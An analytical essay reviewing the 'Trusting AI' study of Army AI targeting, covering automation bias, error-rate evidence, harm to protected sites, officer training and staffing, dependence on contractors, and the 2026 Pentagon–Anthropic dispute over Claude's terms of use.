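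Pfaff draws on a 2021 book by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People pay less attention to a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong, and their own skills may decay, whereas a system that fails more often keeps them alert.

Whether a more reliable system is more dangerous depends on how much less attention its users pay. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 identifications and analysts catch 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. An improved model makes 40 errors, but the analysts have relaxed and catch 40 percent, so 24 get through. If they caught 60 percent, 16 would get through, and the improved model would be safer.

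"Trusting AI" suggests that the controller could reduce automation bias by showing people when the machine's confidence is low. That could help with low-confidence detections, but officers might then check high-confidence ones less carefully. Staffs could test for this by adding known errors to the analysts' queue during training and counting how many the analysts catch.

### Less harm, and to whom

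Pfaff and colleagues see good reason to use a system that does at least as well as people working alone, even though it will sometimes kill civilians. They think it could do better than people because a classifier does not get tired, frightened or angry, or seek revenge.

"Trusting AI" requires a demonstrable connection between using the AI and reducing harm to protected people. It rejects the argument that a more lethal system is justified because it might end a war sooner and save lives overall, even if it killed more civilians in the meantime. It does so because advocates of bombing cities in the Second World War made similar arguments, but the bombing often did little to weaken the enemy's resolve and may sometimes have strengthened it.

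A system that reduces total errors can still fail the test, because the remaining harm may fall on particular groups. The study's examples include a classifier that more often mistakes people of one ethnicity for soldiers, or mosques, schools and hospitals for military buildings. Suppose analysts working alone would mistakenly strike 60 homes and two hospitals, and analysts with AI would mistakenly strike 30 homes and six hospitals. The total falls from 62 to 36, but the system fails the test because patients and medical staff are worse off.

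The study takes its fairness condition from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. An action is fair if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. This is very demanding because, as "Trusting AI" points out, machines make different mistakes from people, so almost any new system is likely to increase some group's risk. Read strictly, the condition could rule out a system that halved civilian deaths but slightly increased the danger to one kind of building.

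"Trusting AI" ultimately makes a weaker recommendation, that staffs should look for biases and correct them, and that the commander should allow for any they can't correct when setting the risk tolerance. This is more practical, but it turns a condition into one consideration among several. It also leaves open how much extra danger to a hospital a commander may accept in return for fewer deaths elsewhere.

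### The tank and the school bus

A commander can allow for such a bias only if the system's output shows the danger. The study gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that is 80 percent confident it has found a tank. There is then a 20 percent chance that the object is something else, such as a lorry, a shed or a heap of scrap. If one in 100 of the things in the area that the model could confuse with a tank is a school bus, the chance of hitting one is 20 percent of 1 percent, or one in 500, and a commander might reasonably fire.

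Now suppose the model's output is 80 percent tank and 20 percent school bus. The probability of a tank is the same, but the chance of hitting a bus is now one in five. A commander who would fire in the first situation could reasonably refuse in this one.

The study does not spell out that the scores in its example would leave out the chance of a school bus. The sample card's six categories are all military vehicles, so the remaining 20 percent would go to howitzers, minelayers and so on. A real bus could even receive the 80 percent score for "tank".

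Pfaff and colleagues recommend training models to recognise things that soldiers must not attack. This would help, provided the system also passed on the warning. A controller that used only the score for "tank" and the commander's risk tolerance would not take the warning into account. If developers lack the time or images to add school buses, they recommend that the commander lower the risk tolerance wherever buses could be mistaken for tanks. This is sensible, but it would also slow strikes on real tanks.

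### Project Ridgway's error rate

After watching three Scarlet Dragon exercises, Pfaff and colleagues reported that the system had "an error rate comparable to, if not lower than, human targeteers". If true, this would largely meet their ethical test. But they give no error rates for the system or the humans, and do not say how many targets they counted, what they counted as an error or what the weather was like.

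An exercise with too few targets could easily make a worse system look comparable. If people and the machine both have a true error rate of 10 percent and each examine 100 targets, their measured rates could differ by about eight percentage points through chance alone. With 2,000 targets each, that difference falls to about two points.

An average error rate can also hide the conditions in which a model fails. Suppose analysts and a model each identify 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them in snow. The analysts get 10 percent wrong in any weather, while the model gets 5 percent wrong in clear conditions and 40 percent wrong in snow. The model makes 85 errors (45 in clear conditions and 40 in snow) compared with the analysts' 100, but its error rate in snow is four times theirs.

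If the error rate covers only targets that people had already confirmed, it measures the combined performance of the machine and its human reviewers. It would be poor evidence for using the controller to reduce the number of reviewers.

Finally, an error rate for finding military vehicles is weak evidence of how often civilians would be harmed. An exercise on a military range is unlikely to include many school buses or hospitals, so a model could do very well there even if it would often mistake them for targets, which is the kind of error the ethical test is mainly about. The corps could place civilian vehicles and buildings among the targets and count how often analysts, with and without AI, marked them for attack.

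## Training, careers and dependence on private companies

Someone on the staff has to design a test like that, manage the data, and notice when a model starts to fail. Pfaff and colleagues found very few people in the Army who could do this work, and most of them were headed for jobs well away from a corps headquarters.

### The shortage

The Army already had a plan to train people at three levels. Senior leaders would take a short course on managing data and applying it to AI. Professionals with a master's-level education would build data systems, retrain models and evaluate updates before anyone used them. Technicians, from enlisted soldiers to junior officers, would spend less than a year learning cloud computing, basic programming and the fundamentals of AI.

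About 40 officers had graduated from the first two cohorts of the AI Scholars Program, which educates officers at universities. Most were going to the Artificial Intelligence Integration Center or to other posts serving the Army as a whole. Pfaff and colleagues thought it might be several years before many reached a corps.

The Army also had trouble finding the experts it already had. It had recently created three AI skill identifiers, which are codes in officers' records for skills outside their normal career field. Pfaff and colleagues searched the Army's assignment system and found three officers with the code for AI cloud technicians and none with the codes for technician-users or autonomous systems engineers. The Army probably had more AI experts than the search found, because it had sent officers to study AI so that they could teach at West Point, and their records may not have included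 a code.

Even a corps that found the right officer might have no post to offer, because each unit's posts are set by an official list. Changing the list takes at least one to two years, and Army headquarters then publishes the new one 12 to 18 months before it takes effect, so creating and filling a new kind of post could take three years or more. The XVIII Airborne Corps could complete about 12 of its 90-day rounds of software development in that time.

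The Army's online job market doesn't solve this, because units advertise most posts for a particular speciality. A few posts are open to any officer, but a branch can release people for them only after it has filled its own posts. Infantry, armour and artillery usually have officers to spare but technical fields rarely do, so the open posts that could take a data scientist tend to go to officers from other fields.

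### Four proposals and a point of doctrine

The broadest proposal is to teach AI literacy in officer commissioning courses and other entry-level training. Pfaff and colleagues think nearly every soldier will need some understanding of AI, whereas an air force can work well even if most of its members can't fly. They don't give a syllabus, but a sensible minimum would be learning to read a model card and to ask for error rates under local conditions. New officers would take decades to become corps commanders, so the officers who set the risk tolerance today would need their own course.

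"Trusting AI" also recommends that the Army create more skill identifiers as it discovers new needs. They would work like the code for officers with experience of joint operations, who keep their original career field. The Scarlet Dragon exercises, for example, revealed a need for someone who understands the whole path from incoming data to final output and can keep it calibrated. A new code is easy to create, but the search that found only three officers suggests that codes achieve little unless somebody keeps the records up to date. A code also doesn't entitle an officer to repeated postings that use the skill, so the officer could learn the work once and then forget it.

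A technology corps would be more centralised. In the Army's logistics corps, captains and more senior officers from the Ordnance, Quartermaster and Transportation branches take a common course and can then fill the same kinds of post. A technology corps would similarly combine specialities such as network engineering, electronic warfare, space operations and operations research, and send people to the units that needed them most.

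These specialists are less interchangeable than their shared title suggests. The XVIII Airborne Corps had three space officers and two simulation officers when Pfaff and colleagues wrote. Their place in the targeting process made them good candidates to help integrate AI, but they would still have needed training on the job. Relying on them for this could also have weakened the skills the Army had educated them to use.

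The remaining proposal is to open posts to several specialities. A technical post might accept either a signals officer or an officer from one of the technical fields. Units could also search for officers by AI experience instead of by branch, which would help them find former West Point teachers whose records lack the right code. This is probably the fastest way to get more from existing officers, but it doesn't produce any new ones.

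On doctrine, Pfaff and colleagues mainly suggest applying mission command, the Army's practice of delegating decisions within the commander's intent, to the final approval of strikes. Several targeting officers would have authority to approve strikes, and any headquarters sharing responsibility for the area could take over targets from a busier one. Pfaff and colleagues do not propose a new manual.

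With five approval posts instead of one, officers handling two thousand targets a day would have about three and a half minutes for each, up from 43 seconds. But the officers would need to apply similar standards. If a corps and one of its divisions set different risk tolerances, the same uncertain detection could be inspected at one headquarters but not the other. "Trusting AI" does not specify whose setting would apply.

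In the later *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff writes that current doctrine and plans for new command systems already provide a foundation for using AI, and he does not call for a doctrinal overhaul. He thinks the Army still needs a clearer account of how to design systems whose conclusions people have reason to trust.

### What the Army has done since

Several later measures resemble these proposals, although the Army may have arrived at them independently. The closest is 49B, a career speciality for AI and machine-learning officers that the Army created on 31 October 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025). According to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025), volunteers could apply to transfer from January 2026, and the Army planned to reclassify those it selected by the end of the fiscal year in September. They would receive graduate-level training and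 learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems.

This goes further than another skill identifier, because 49B is an officer's main career field. It also fits the existing job market, where a unit can advertise for that speciality by name. But the unit still needs an approved post, and in the announcement the Army doesn't say how many officers it wants or how many will go to a corps. If most of them join central organisations, as the early AI Scholars did, the shortage that worried Pfaff and colleagues will persist.

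The Army has also created narrower technical jobs. The first ten robotics technicians graduated in 2026 (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*). They will advise commanders on using autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). Space operations officers, whom the study would have placed in the technology corps, got their own branch in June (Terrill, 2026, *Army launches new branch for military space operations*). That looks like a move towards separate specialities, but it doesn't rule out a technology corps, since the logistics corps also draws on separate branches.

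Training has expanded mainly for people well into their careers. At the Army's staff college, 130 students completed a new elective (U.S. Army, *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*). The Army Research Laboratory taught a course to 25 mid-career soldiers and three civilians (U.S. Army, *Army scientists train Soldiers on how to leverage AI technologies*, 2025). War College faculty taught a two-day course to the Pennsylvania National Guard in February 2026 (Smith, *AI education enhances workforce productivity*, 2026).

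These courses fit the study's general call for AI literacy but not its proposal for entry-level education. The Marine Corps has come closer to universal training by requiring every Marine to complete a basic AI course by the end of 2026, according to Marine Corps Times' *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end* (2026). The course is meant to familiarise Marines with tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and a Marine could complete it without learning what to ask about a classifier's performance, such as what share of tanks it detects in snow.

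The Army has brought in outside expertise in a way the study didn't propose, by commissioning senior technology executives as part-time advisers in Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit. Its first four members, commissioned in 2025, included the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. Three more joined in June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The first group advised on munitions supply data, investment in the Army's own factories and depots, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology.

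These executives may help generals make better purchases, but seven part-time advisers can't maintain the data at a corps headquarters. They can also keep their civilian careers, so the Army has to guard against conflicts of interest when an adviser's employer wants to sell it software. The Army says it has also cut the time needed to bring skilled civilians in as officers from more than 18 months to about six, a related reform that may matter more to ordinary units.

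### Who owns the algorithm

More trained officers would reduce the Army's dependence on companies but not end it. In the systems Pfaff and colleagues studied, the government owned the data that went into the algorithms and the information that came out. It didn't own the algorithms or have direct access to them, so it would have needed companies to help operate the systems even if it had trained enough soldiers.

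Pfaff and colleagues distinguish the Army's reliance on contractors for AI from the Air Force's use of contractors to fly drones. The Air Force had posts for drone pilots but too few pilots to fill them. An Army corps had no AI posts, and the Army had too few qualified people to fill such posts if it created them. Pfaff and colleagues expect the problem to ease as the Army creates posts and trains people, unless it chooses to keep relying mainly on contractors.

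In that case, "Trusting AI" warns, the military could become a "technocratic bureaucracy" in which officers manage civilians' skills while a relatively small number of soldiers take the physical risks. The military would arguably no longer be a profession, because other people would be applying the expert knowledge needed to defend the country.

Dependence on private companies seems a real danger to officers' expertise if contractors write the software and also choose the data, judge the model's performance and advise on when to use it. The danger seems much smaller if they only write the software. The Army has long bought tanks that it couldn't build, and its officers remained experts in tank warfare. One important difference with AI is that a supplier can keep changing a model after delivery, so an officer who learned how last month's version behaved may not understand this month's as well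 as expected.

Pfaff and colleagues nevertheless write that lacking access to the algorithm is "not necessarily a problem", because few people at a corps could understand or alter it. That is reasonable as far as inspection goes, since a staff can test a model without reading its code. But the model's owner also sets the terms for using it, and those terms became the subject of a major dispute in 2026.

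### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of general-purpose AI models. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

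On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Eastman (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the Pentagon argued it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. There is a good democratic argument for this, since elected governments and the law decide what an army may do, and an unelected company could otherwise veto a lawful mission.

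Anthropic responded to the penalty as well as the restrictions. It argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from somebody else, but labeling the supplier a security risk goes further.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny reported that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude posed a national security risk.

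Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues, according to Bot Mutiny, that the ruling conflicts with a northern California federal court's decision on a parallel designation of the company. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the September ruling stood.

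Whichever side wins, the dispute suggests that lack of access is not a minor matter, because the Pentagon treated a supplier's terms of use as a possible threat to its operations. But the disagreement was about permission and control, so reading Claude's code would not have settled it. An army would get more protection from the right to keep using a version it has tested, advance notice of changes, and a replacement that its staff already know how to use.

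The Pentagon has other suppliers. On 31 August it added a version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI tools, for work with controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Having several suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one company, but no less dependent on the industry. A staff that switches models also has to learn the new model's errors from the beginning.

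### What the public expects

Private suppliers may affect how the public sees military service. Pfaff and colleagues argue that society honours soldiers partly because they accept danger and hardship on its behalf. If civilians do more of the skilled work and machines keep more soldiers out of danger, people may come to see soldiers as technicians, which could change who joins.

By lowering the risk to soldiers, AI could also make political leaders more willing to use force. Any weapon that keeps soldiers at a distance can have the same effect, and Pfaff and colleagues add that precise strikes can sometimes limit a conflict. They still want senior officers to warn civilian leaders against relying too much on AI.

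A military that promises precision can later lose public support. If it made two thousand strikes a day and 99 percent hit the intended kind of target, the other 20 a day would add up to about 600 mistakes in a month. A public that expected an almost bloodless war would see pictures of some of them. Pfaff and colleagues note that the public may be right to withdraw support from a war that serves no vital interest, but that losing support in a war of national defence could be disastrous. They advise keeping public expectations accurate, which would be easier if the Army published error rates that outsiders could check.
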